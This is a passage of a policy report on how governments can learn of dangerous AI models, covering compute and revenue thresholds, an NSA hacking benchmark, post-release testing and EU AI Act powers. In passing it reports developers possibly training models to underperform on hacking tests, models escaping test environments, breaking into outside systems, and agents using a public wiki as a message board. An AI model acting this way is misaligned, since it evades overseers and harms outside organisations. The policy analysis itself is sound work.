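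A developer can do this calculation before the model exists. In its guidelines on the AI Act, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to estimate total training compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if they expect to exceed the threshold. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research centre, that a full training run typically takes two to six months. Officials could therefore hear of a model long before its launch, but at that point they would know its size and almost nothing about its abilities.

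### Checking a developer's figure

The EU's compute threshold relies on developers' own calculations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that all three jurisdictions it compared relied on self-reported figures, and that none had an independent technical way to verify them. This reporting still differs from voluntary sharing because a developer that stays silent breaks the law. The required figure is also one that developers can calculate from their training plans, rather than an alarming test result.

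Erben and colleagues suggested that regulators ask for a second estimate based on hardware. The developer multiplies the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed the chips achieved, and the running time. If the developer trained the example model on 16,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and ran them at 40% of that speed for 130 days, the estimate is again about 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

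Honest estimates by the two methods can differ by a factor of two. The example model would still be well above the EU's threshold if the true figure were half the estimate, but it would also be above California's if the true figure were double. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the Commission's guidelines allow an error of 30%, which would not move the example across either threshold, so small errors matter only for models near one. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two estimates as evidence that a developer had broken the rules.

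A dishonest developer could make both estimates agree, so a government would need outside records to verify them. Cloud companies' billing records show how many chips each customer rented and for how long. Governments could make these companies identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify customers to prevent money laundering, and could keep a register of who owns large clusters of chips. Electricity use gives another rough check. Erben and colleagues also suggested investigating any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute, which might reveal a large undeclared training run.

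Each check has gaps. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments to obtain many of the records. A developer can split a training run between several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud provider. It is also unclear whether the AI Act lets officials demand these records from cloud companies. If it did, compute would score higher for independence than it does in the table, because officials could find a large training run even if the developer did not disclose it.

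### Why compute is a poor guide to danger

Regulators chose compute because more of it generally makes a model better at predicting text. But it is a much weaker guide to any particular ability, such as breaking into a network. Erben and colleagues found that training after the main run can greatly improve specific skills with relatively little compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, used only about 20% of its compute budget for the model R1 on this later stage, which improved the model's reasoning.

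Methods also improve, so developers need less compute each year to reach the same level of ability. If the requirement fell by two-thirds each year, a developer could match the example model two years later with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU's threshold, so unless the threshold changed, it would not cover the new model, which would be as dangerous as the first. The rate here is hypothetical, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect.

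The line also misses abilities that come from compute used after training. A model can often solve harder problems if it has more time to work on them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing compute thresholds and found that none imposes any duty based on this use of compute, called inference. It still considered training compute useful as a first screen for models that may be highly capable.

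Another gap arises when one company modifies another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the modifying company takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that is more than 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone could remove a model's safeguards or teach it a dangerous skill with far less compute.

Compute thresholds also often cover models that they shouldn't. These can be inefficient models with unremarkable abilities, or older ones that newer models have overtaken. Erben and colleagues thought the EU's threshold covered too many such models and recommended raising it to 10²⁶, so that officials could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. The example model would then fall outside the presumption. Under Article 52 of the Act, a developer whose model is above the threshold can already argue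 that the model is an exception, but it has to persuade the Commission.

A developer could avoid the threshold by training a small model on the answers of a large one, or by splitting the work into stages and claiming that each produced a separate model. The Commission's guidelines partly prevent the second tactic by treating everything a developer does after the start of the main training run as part of the same model. Erben and colleagues warned that any definition would encourage designs that comply with its wording but not its purpose.

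According to *The Closing Window* (2026), such thresholds work only if advanced models need large clusters that someone monitors and models below the threshold are not dangerous. Developers could undermine the first condition by splitting one training run across many smaller, permitted clusters. The paper suggested limiting the total memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers between them. Both measures would make the system more intrusive, and capable adversaries might still evade the checks on transfers.

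Keeping the threshold current takes moderate effort, mostly because officials have to decide what it is for. They have to lower it as methods improve if they want to cover every model with a certain level of ability, or raise it as training runs grow if they want to cover only the leading models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported that the compute used for frontier models had doubled about every six months. On that trend, a developer that had just trained the example model would pass California's threshold about three months later. Erben and colleagues proposed reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year, but warned that companies might time their projects around the reviews or disclose information selectively to influence the outcome.

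### Revenue and research spending

A government can also apply rules only to companies above a certain size. California's law puts its heavier duties on developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP and also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including the revenue of affiliates. The developer of the example model would not have those duties, whatever its revenue, unless it had also trained a model above the compute threshold.

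Companies report revenue for reasons unrelated to AI safety. Investors and tax authorities want the figure, auditors often check it, and a company that hid $500 million in revenue from all of them would be committing fraud. Withholding a model from government testers doesn't change a developer's revenue, so a revenue threshold doesn't penalize developers for sharing their models. Its weakness is that a company's sales don't show how dangerous its models are.

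A threshold based on revenue alone would cover a large retailer with a simple customer-service model but miss a laboratory that had raised $2 billion from investors, trained an extremely capable model and sold nothing. Missing the laboratory is the more serious error, because a company that keeps its best model for internal use may have little revenue from it. A threshold based on research spending would cover the laboratory, but companies could evade it more easily by recording computing bills as ordinary operating costs or by accepting computing time from an investor instead of cash.

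Counting affiliates' revenue prevents a developer from avoiding the threshold by moving its sales to a sister company. But a small independent company could still train a model and license it to a large one, and officials would find it hard to check a foreign laboratory's accounts, so company size is a poor way to find dangerous models. It is still a sensible way to exempt small firms from paperwork, because revenue keeps its meaning when training methods change and legislators need to adjust the threshold only for inflation or a large change in the industry.

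### A government benchmark for hacking ability

Measuring what a model can do avoids these proxies. Executive Order 14409 does this for cyber capabilities. It uses a classified benchmark and a threshold that the director of the NSA applies, and the developer neither sets the threshold nor scores its own model.

The NSA can test a model that is already on the market without the developer's permission. Before release, it can apply its threshold only to models that developers submit, unless it obtains a model in some other way. Some critics think developers have no say at all. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, wrote that "Being labeled a ‘covered frontier model’ isn't voluntary at all" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He argued that developers can choose only whether to hand over access afterwards, and cannot see or contest the benchmark. He is right about models already on the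 market, but not about unreleased models that the NSA can get only from their developers.

The NSA's statements suggest that it does not yet have all the access it wants. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, reported on comments by the agency's deputy director, who did not say which companies were taking part in the testing scheme. For unreleased models, the government sets the threshold but developers control the evidence of whether a model crosses it, so a developer that fears a bad result can avoid it by not taking the test.

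The benchmark can also misclassify a model that a developer does submit. Evaluators may fail to draw out an ability that a skilled attacker would find later. Conversely, a high score for finding software flaws does not show whether attackers or defenders will benefit more, or whether the model's safeguards would stop attackers. The August framework reportedly covers only "state-of-the-art" models, so it could exclude dangerous ones. A model released next year with the same hacking skills as Claude Mythos Preview could be just as dangerous but no longer state of the art. Sources told Axios that many companies with less advanced systems would probably be left out.

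A developer could cheat on the test by submitting an early version, or one that it had trained to do badly at hacking tasks. Officials could catch this by running the same benchmark again after release and comparing the scores. Keeping the questions secret would also help, since a developer cannot prepare a model for questions it has never seen. But then an honest developer cannot tell whether its model will pass, so it cannot plan for this threshold as it can for one set at 10²⁵ FLOP.

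A more open version of such a threshold is possible. Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, introduced in the Senate in July, defines a frontier model as one that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at seriously dangerous tasks. The words "could be modified" cover a model whose safeguards hide its abilities. A board of officials and outside experts would decide how to test for these abilities and periodically reassess the tests. The board would normally have to give public notice of its meetings, and developers could contest whether a model belonged on the public register.

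The bill would cover more kinds of danger than the order's benchmark, including threats to public health. But almost any capable model could be modified to do something dangerous, so the definition could cover too many models until the board made it more precise. The developer would also be the first to judge whether its unreleased model qualified, and even with a clear definition, officials might not know the model existed.

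A capability test takes more work to keep current than the other designs. Evaluators have to replace tasks once most models can do them, check whether new tools improve a model's score, and write separate tests for each kind of danger. UK AISI estimated in February that cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, so a test could quickly become too easy. Officials may want to keep the threshold fixed if it marks a specific level of danger, but they would then have more models to examine every year.

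### Testing models after release

Once a model is released, testers can get it as any customer would. CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 this way, and officials could test every important model within days of its launch. A developer cannot avoid this by disclosing nothing, although it can delay the launch or keep its strongest model for itself.

Open-weight models are the easiest to test thoroughly, because evaluators can download them, remove the safeguards and measure what the models can do without them. The White House at first left these models out of its August framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy as saying the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. Post-release testing can cover those models, but once people have downloaded a dangerous model, nobody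 can recall every copy, so enforcement triggered by the results may come too late to prevent the harm.

A closed model is easier to withdraw but harder to test, because outsiders usually see it only with its safeguards on and cannot be sure which version they are using. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model they were using was the one in the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek used the same product name for ten documented releases over 19 months.

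The companies' contracts are another obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine either restricted benchmarking explicitly or banned competitive uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access under a clause of this kind, and the press reported that benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. A government agency may be able to override such terms or negotiate an exception. Independent researchers have less protection, although they could find many more problems than one small office.

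These limits create errors in both directions. A test can miss an ability because the safeguards block it that week, or officials can restrict a model for a flaw the developer has already fixed. A developer could also improve its model's results on well-known tests without making the model safer, or apply stricter safeguards to accounts it suspects belong to evaluators. Officials can respond by using ordinary-looking accounts, changing their questions, and recording the exact version whenever the company provides one.

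Keeping the results current means repeating the tests. Abraham and Bucknall proposed a full re-evaluation when a model's abilities change by more than a set amount, and a simpler record when the company changes a component such as a safety classifier. Outsiders can detect some changes by regularly sending the model the same large set of questions, but they would need the company to explain what had changed. It is technically possible to identify versions more precisely. The hosting company Replicate gives each version a code calculated from its contents, so an evaluator can later confirm that a version is identical to the one tested.

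Publication also matters, because a developer's decision to share a model depends on how likely it thinks the model's flaws are to be discovered. If officials find dangerous flaws in released models but tell nobody, other developers have no reason to expect that theirs will be found. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) mentions reports that CAISI was told to stop publishing its findings. Such a policy would keep useful details from attackers, but it would also weaken the incentive that testing gives other companies to share. Officials could publish the number and seriousness of the flaws they find without describing how to exploit them.

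### Designation by the European Commission

Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel (European Commission, *Article 52*). It can do this even if the model falls below the compute threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP or the developer never notified it. The criteria include the number of parameters, the size of the training data and the number of registered users.

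An alert needs the support of an expert panel, not just one official's suspicion. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the panel has 60 members, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 and who must be independent of AI developers. A simple majority must approve an alert. If at least a third of its members agree, the panel can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, though the EU's AI Office can refuse. The European Commission's *Article 90* sets out what an alert must contain, including the relevant facts and the panel's reasons.

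An alert leads to an investigation first. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, and to fine a company that breaks the rules, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). In Washington that June, an export restriction came the day after a single phone call from Amazon's chief executive. A European alert would probably take longer, but the vote and the written reasons should filter out some weak or self-interested claims before they harm a developer.

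Designation can catch a small but dangerous model that a numerical threshold would miss, but it is less predictable because developers cannot be sure in advance which models the Commission will choose. The Commission could designate a harmless model because it is popular, and the developer could not request a reassessment for at least six months. It could also miss a model with few users whose abilities no outsider has noticed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *Beyond Training* noted that the Act's exemptions for internal use make oversight harder.

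A developer could game the criteria by limiting registered users or publishing little about a model's size. This would probably work only for a while, because the criteria do not bind the Commission to a single number. Keeping the system current takes the experts' time and requires officials to follow new releases, but nobody has to rewrite a formula whenever training methods change. The Commission can also amend the criteria without a new law.

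### Reports from customers, rivals and employees

Amazon's report about Fable 5 was a third-party trigger. Reports like this score highest for independence because the developer doesn't have to do the measuring or supply the data.

Reports of flaws are less reliable than tests that officials run themselves, as the dispute over Amazon's report showed. The person reporting a flaw may misunderstand it, and a rival may exaggerate one to delay a competing launch. Such reports can do great damage if officials impose a restriction before checking them. Officials would do better to treat a report as a reason to examine the model and to check whether other models on the market can do the same thing.

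Outsiders also miss a great deal, because customers mostly find flaws related to their own work and few will test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Employees know more, particularly about unreleased models. Erben and colleagues recommended protected channels for staff at AI developers and cloud companies to report undeclared training runs. But employees may fear for their careers, and those who own shares in the company could lose money if a report stopped a launch.

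A developer can make reports less likely without breaking any rule, by giving early access to fewer partners or letting fewer employees see worrying results. Either would reduce scrutiny of the model before its public release, when outsiders could help most.

Warner's bill would create a channel for companies, public bodies, civil society groups and academic researchers to report suspected AI incidents to NIST. It would keep the identities of affected parties confidential and link reports about the same event, so that officials do not count one flaw several times. The reporting provision does not mention individual employees, who would be the most useful source on internal models. The channel would cost little to keep current, since the people reporting choose what to look for as the technology changes. Most of the money would go to hiring people who can tell a serious report from a mistaken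 one.

### How much each design raises the chance of discovery

In the earlier model of a developer's choice, r was the probability that officials would learn of a problem even if the developer didn't share its AI model. In the first row of the table, r was 0.2 and the developer did better by withholding. With the other figures in that row unchanged, it switched to sharing when r reached 0.7.

A revenue threshold leaves r at about 0.2, because officials learn nothing from it about a particular model. A compute threshold alone raises r only slightly. Officials learn that a large model is coming, so they can prepare tests for its launch or question its developer, but they do not learn that it can attack a hospital's network. The NSA's benchmark gives them no further information before release if the developer keeps the model to itself. These thresholds can, however, determine which companies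 have legal duties, so that sharing a model does not bring it under rules it would otherwise have escaped.

Tests after release and third-party reports raise r directly. Suppose government testers have a 0.5 probability of finding the problem in a released model, and outsiders have a 0.4 probability. If the two are independent, the probability that at least one finds it is r = 1 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.7, which is just enough for the developer to share. In practice, both groups tend to find the same easy problems. If outsiders found only what the testers would have found anyway, r would stay at 0.5 and the developer would withhold. Adding more people who ask similar questions would therefore not raise r much, but adding a specialist in biological weapons might.

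EU designation raises r for a different reason. An alert from the panel can turn a vague suspicion into a demand for documents and access to the model, although the designation decision itself reveals no problems. If the panel noticed half of the problems that testers and outsiders had missed, and the investigation confirmed all of them, r would rise from 0.5 to 0.75. The real figure is unknown because the Commission has had these enforcement powers only since August.

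None of this helps much with a model that a company never releases. If there is a 0.4 probability that employees would reveal a problem, the expected extra cost of sharing in the example is $60 million, twice the benefit, so the developer still would not share the model. With a compute threshold backed by cloud and chip records, officials could at least learn that such a model exists, but they would need a legal right to examine it to find out what it can do.

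## Laws that compel developers to give evaluators access

The European Union has had a legal right to examine AI models since August 2026, although lawyers dispute how far that right applies before release. China requires a security assessment before a public launch. In the United States, federal testing is still formally voluntary, but some states require reports.

### What changes when refusal is unlawful

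In the earlier example, a full government test cost the developer $70 million on average, withholding the model cost $20 million and a shallow test cost $15 million. A legal duty adds a penalty to the two cheaper choices. Officials will always notice if a developer refuses a formal request, so a penalty of just over $50 million is enough to deter refusal. Shallow cooperation is harder to notice. If the penalty for it is $600 million, the developer prefers the full test once it thinks officials have more than about a 9% chance of catching it. If the penalty is $60 million, that chance has to exceed about 92%. Compulsory access therefore depends on evaluators who can tell when cooperation is shallow, particularly if fines are small.

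A developer also has lawful ways to give officials less information. It can run fewer of its own tests, as Matthews and Postlewaite's theory predicts sellers will do when a law forces them to disclose their results. Its staff can put less in writing, interpret each question narrowly and take all the time allowed for each answer. A minimal answer to a compulsory request may look like full compliance, whereas officials who are openly refused under a voluntary scheme at least know they are missing something.

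### The European Union's powers

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that may pose a systemic risk. The duties include assessing risks, reporting incidents and adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026). The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model among the risks. Because the Act requires testing, a developer cannot lawfully avoid bad results by not looking for them, though it can still choose easy tests.

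The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers that it can use in turn:

1. It can demand documents and information from a developer (Article 91).
2. If those are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel raises an alert, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so (Article 92).
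3. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can order the developer to fix the problem or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

Before giving such an order, the office can discuss the problem with the developer. If the developer offers to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and take no further action. In June, Anthropic reached a similar agreement with the US government, but only after its models had gone offline.

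The European Commission can demand much deeper access than a customer gets. Its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, and allows evaluators access to everything the developer's own employees can use. The Commission sets a deadline with each demand. The developer must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can make the developer switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. On paper, these rules prohibit several ways of sharing less, such as granting access late or supplying only a version with every safeguard on.

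A developer that breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the same ceiling for refusing access to a model and for giving incomplete or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the ceiling is €600 million. If refusal carried a much lower fine, a developer with a dangerous model might refuse access and pay the fine.

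The Act still gives a developer with bad news a reason to say as little as the law allows, because the office that receives the information can also restrict the model. A serious systemic risk can be enough for a restriction, even if the developer has broken no rule. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. This requires both an initial finding that the developer has infringed the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. These conditions are clearer than those in Washington's June letter to Anthropic.

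The Act also does not make developers submit every model for a government test before release; the Commission has to ask for one. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* reported that the Commission can demand an evaluation before a model's release in the region. However, lawyers cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) argue that the Act's exemption for research covers a developer's testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt about models that escape from a test environment. If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers are weakest for unreleased models, which officials have the most trouble examining by other means.

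The Act gives developers some reasons to cooperate before they have to. Many have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply. According to Christoph, the Commission has said it will place more trust in companies that sign and will ask the others for more information, in greater detail. The Commission must also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

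### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. They must also regularly send the office summaries of any catastrophic risk assessments they have made of their internal model use. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. In May 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which also requires incident reports.

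Graylin and Rosenwasser's comparison of these laws lists no state power to test a model. The states mostly depend on what developers find and write down, so a company that has done little assessment can report little. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is also small compared with the cost of a delayed launch. However, the laws cover some models that the public never sees. From a summary of internal risks, officials could at least learn that a dangerous model exists, which they could not learn from outside testers.

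### China's review before public release

China has the broadest compulsory review before release. Providers must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, before they launch any generative AI service for the public. Graylin and Rosenwasser wrote that more than 700 large models had completed the filing by the end of 2025. Providers must display the filing numbers on their products, and the regulator can fine, suspend or blacklist them.

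A company that wants Chinese customers therefore cannot decline the review. But the duty applies to public-facing services, so it doesn't let officials examine a model that a company uses only internally. The review also covers more than safety. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, wrote that the Chinese government designed the system as a light requirement, but regulators came to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on ideology as well. The number of filings shows that companies comply, but not what officials learn about a model's ability to break into networks or help make a weapon. A company that expects questions about political content may put most of its effort into preparing for those.

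### Amodei's proposal

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for binding federal rules on 10 June 2026, two days before the government imposed export controls on his company's models. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, and wrote that the release of models below high safety standards "should be blocked or reversed". His proposal would have third parties carry out mandatory testing, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*.

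Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) proposes requiring the largest developers to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and include any substantially riskier models they use internally. An independent evaluator would get the unredacted report, access to the most capable models and reasonable answers to its questions, and would publish its own review.

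A government agency could then act on any of four grounds:

- The developer has not completed or published a required document or evaluation.
- The evaluator is unqualified or has a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's review finds that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe, even with its safeguards.

The agency could fine the developer or ban it from deploying further models until it corrects the problem. In extreme cases, it could restrict a model already in use. The third ground is particularly useful against a developer that cooperates in name only, because it would let the agency stop a launch for shallow testing alone.

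The framework is milder than the essay's comparison with drugs suggests. Developers would have to engage an evaluator "regularly" but would not need a government test before each release, so a model could launch between reviews. The framework gives a range of options for the blocking power. One would limit the agency to the four grounds and forbid it to act on its own view of the risk. Under that rule, Amazon's report about Fable 5 could not by itself have justified the June controls, but officials also could not act on a danger they had noticed and the evaluator had missed.

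Anthropic has an interest in rules that limit officials' discretion and bind its rivals, but those rules would also impose burdens it can now avoid, including an agency with power over its launches. OpenAI had published a competing plan eight days earlier. Under that plan, the evaluator could not block a release, and policymakers would still have to build most of what the regime needed to work, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

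### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several versions of compulsory oversight. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* described a draft that Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released in June. The draft would require independent safety audits and incident reports, and would override state laws on model development for three years. If the federal audits were weak, officials could get less information than the states would have required.

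Trahan also sponsors the FRONTIER Act, which, according to CFO Dive, would let the Commerce Department suspend a model's development or deployment after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". She pressed for hearings after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, and wrote, "We can't run AI safety on the honor system". She used the companies' own disclosures to argue for a power to suspend their models, which is awkward for anyone who wants developers to volunteer bad news.

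In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill for a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill proposes civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If refusing a test counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would take 200 days to reach the $50 million that a developer saves by withholding in the earlier example. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 with a newer model after 84 days, by which time the penalty would have reached $21 million. Regulators would need the power to stop a launch as well as a daily fine of this size.

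All of these are proposals. Any that relied on the Commerce Department would also put the power to restrict models, or the body that oversees them, close to the government's testers, because the department houses CAISI.

### Legal authority and free speech

Without Congress, an American president has little basis for making testing compulsory. In 2023, President Biden ordered frontier developers to share safety test results with the government, but President Trump rescinded the order within hours of taking office, as Loesel recounts. Developers had little reason to reorganise their testing around a duty that could end so quickly. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* (2026) criticised the Trump administration for reaching for "ever more drastic levers of state power" while its June order left oversight voluntary. A statute would answer this criticism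 but not the constitutional objection.

The First Amendment limits the government's power to require permission before someone speaks. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether a model's weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films before cinemas could show them. The ruling required the censor to decide quickly, and to go to court and prove its case if it wanted to stop a film. It also required the court to rule promptly.

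This objection applies much more to a licence than to a duty to give evaluators access, because a test does not stop anyone from publishing. It is strongest for open-weight models, because releasing one means publishing its weights, while a company that runs a closed model on its own servers publishes only the model's answers. Congress could also write the *Freedman* protections into a law. One option in Anthropic's framework comes close, since the agency would have to sue to block a model, and any emergency order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

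### Too few staff, and the delays that follow

A right to examine every model is of little use if an office has enough staff to examine only a few. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that the EU's AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, including 38 on its AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission had asked for 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Christoph cited a Pour Demain report that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone. He added that few outside experts can evaluate frontier models, so hiring contractors would be of limited help.

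Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. A simple calculation supports her view. If a thorough evaluation took eight people six weeks, the 38 members of the safety team could form four groups and complete about 32 evaluations a year. That would cover the leading models, but only if the team had the right skills and did no other work. Other developers would know that their models were unlikely to be examined closely.

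When developers need approval before a launch, staff shortages also cause delays. Even honest developers would lose valuable early sales while they wait. Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that China's AI industry has moved fast despite its reviews. Their filing count is some evidence that reviews don't have to stop an industry, but it doesn't show how long companies waited or how many gave up. The EU mostly avoids queues by not requiring approval before each release, so its officials may not examine a dangerous model until customers already have it.

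### Political misuse

Loesel, who works for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries mainly about how a future government would use the power to approve models, because an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions. It might first ask for proof that a model won't help build cyber weapons, and later ask why the model disagrees with federal policy. He recommended keeping CAISI's voluntary tests instead.

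He wrote in May 2026, before the government used an existing export law to restrict Fable 5. Testing was still voluntary when the government did this, so keeping tests voluntary evidently does not prevent officials from using other powers over a launch. His warning is a better argument against an open-ended power to block models than against a duty to let evaluators examine them. Congress could limit the blocking power to written grounds that apply equally to every developer, and give developers quick access to a court. This would make misuse harder, although officials could still pressure a company informally.

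Political pressure can also lead to too little enforcement. Soares reports that after the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened consequences. The Commission may hesitate to fine an American AI developer or restrict its model if it expects trade retaliation. A developer that also expects retaliation has less to fear from giving an answer with little detail.

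### Whether compulsion produces better information

The first months of EU enforcement provide some evidence, though not yet on the main question. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies, according to Cornelißen's (2026) German article on the EU's threat to recall models, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*. Most recipients were not already in informal contact with the office.

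OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily handed over documents after their models broke into outside organisations. The AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to the Euronews report that Constantin summarised. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the replies in early December and could open formal investigations that month.

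The voluntary documents evidently left out information that officials wanted. The companies may have withheld it, or they may not have known what the office needed. Comparing these documents with the formal replies would show whether the replies contain more, but the Commission has not published that comparison. If investigations follow, other developers will see what happened to two companies that had first cooperated voluntarily, and may wait for a formal request.

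OpenAI's incident report from September suggests that developers can be slow to cooperate even under a legal duty. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had used an Austrian wiki as a message board, and two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received a report. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but according to Cornelißen, OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived. Officials may have received a report only because the law required one, and even then OpenAI may not have sent it promptly.

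Access to models improved before anyone had to use the new powers. The Next Web reported that the EU had sought access to Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June. By 10 September, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, had pointed out that access would become mandatory in August where necessary. Anthropic may have agreed partly because it would soon have had little choice, but it may also have wanted goodwill in a large market. The timing alone is not enough to distinguish between these motives.

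The FAA's experience with automatic error recording suggests that a duty to report works much better when someone can check the reports. The EU has opened confidential channels for employees, and for companies that build on a model, to report violations. This should make false or incomplete answers riskier for developers. Evaluators with employee-level access could check a developer's answers directly. Christoph warned that without such checks, the EU's rules could produce paperwork that meets the legal requirement but gives officials no usable safety information.

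## Legal protection for what developers share voluntarily

Under Executive Order 14409, an American developer that shares an unreleased model has no enforceable promise about what officials will do with the results. In a note on Mondaq, lawyers advised developers to check, before taking part, what they would hand over, who would receive it and how the government would protect it.

Congress or the agencies could settle those questions and keep sharing voluntary, but every rule that does this would stop officials from doing something they can do now.

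### Ball and Frazier's plan for a voluntary test

A month before the order, Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, proposed a scheme that needed no new law. In *Kicking the Tires* (2026), they doubted that the president could compel testing. The most likely legal basis for doing so was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the government direct industry for national defence. But officials mostly use the Act's information-gathering power to inspect companies' records and find weak points in supply chains, so that power is poorly suited to making a developer hand over an AI model.

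Their voluntary alternative has five steps:

1. A developer gives CAISI a model with materially new abilities two or three weeks before general release.
2. CAISI tests it with objective evaluations that it has made public.
3. If the model would expose infrastructure, governments or companies to cyberattacks, CAISI immediately tells CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.
4. CISA's director decides whether a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently", as the Homeland Security Act requires.
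5. If so, CISA can spend from its Cyber Response and Recovery Fund to help likely victims find and fix their weaknesses.

After a bad result, officials protect possible targets and the developer keeps its launch date. The fourth step is the least certain legally. Ball and Frazier thought the mass release of a model like Mythos would probably qualify, but a launch makes many attacks more likely without indicating a specific one.

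They expected developers to agree because refusing could look terrible later, for example if a company released a model that was very good at hacking days before the November elections and the losers blamed it. They also wanted CISA to treat shared information as carefully as it treats vulnerability reports from private researchers. But they proposed no limit on the Commerce Department's export powers, which the department used against Anthropic five weeks later.

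### Separating testers from enforcers

Under a rule of separation, the office that tests a model has no power to restrict it. OpenAI's June blueprint applies this rule to compulsory tests as well. CAISI could only recommend changes, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response.

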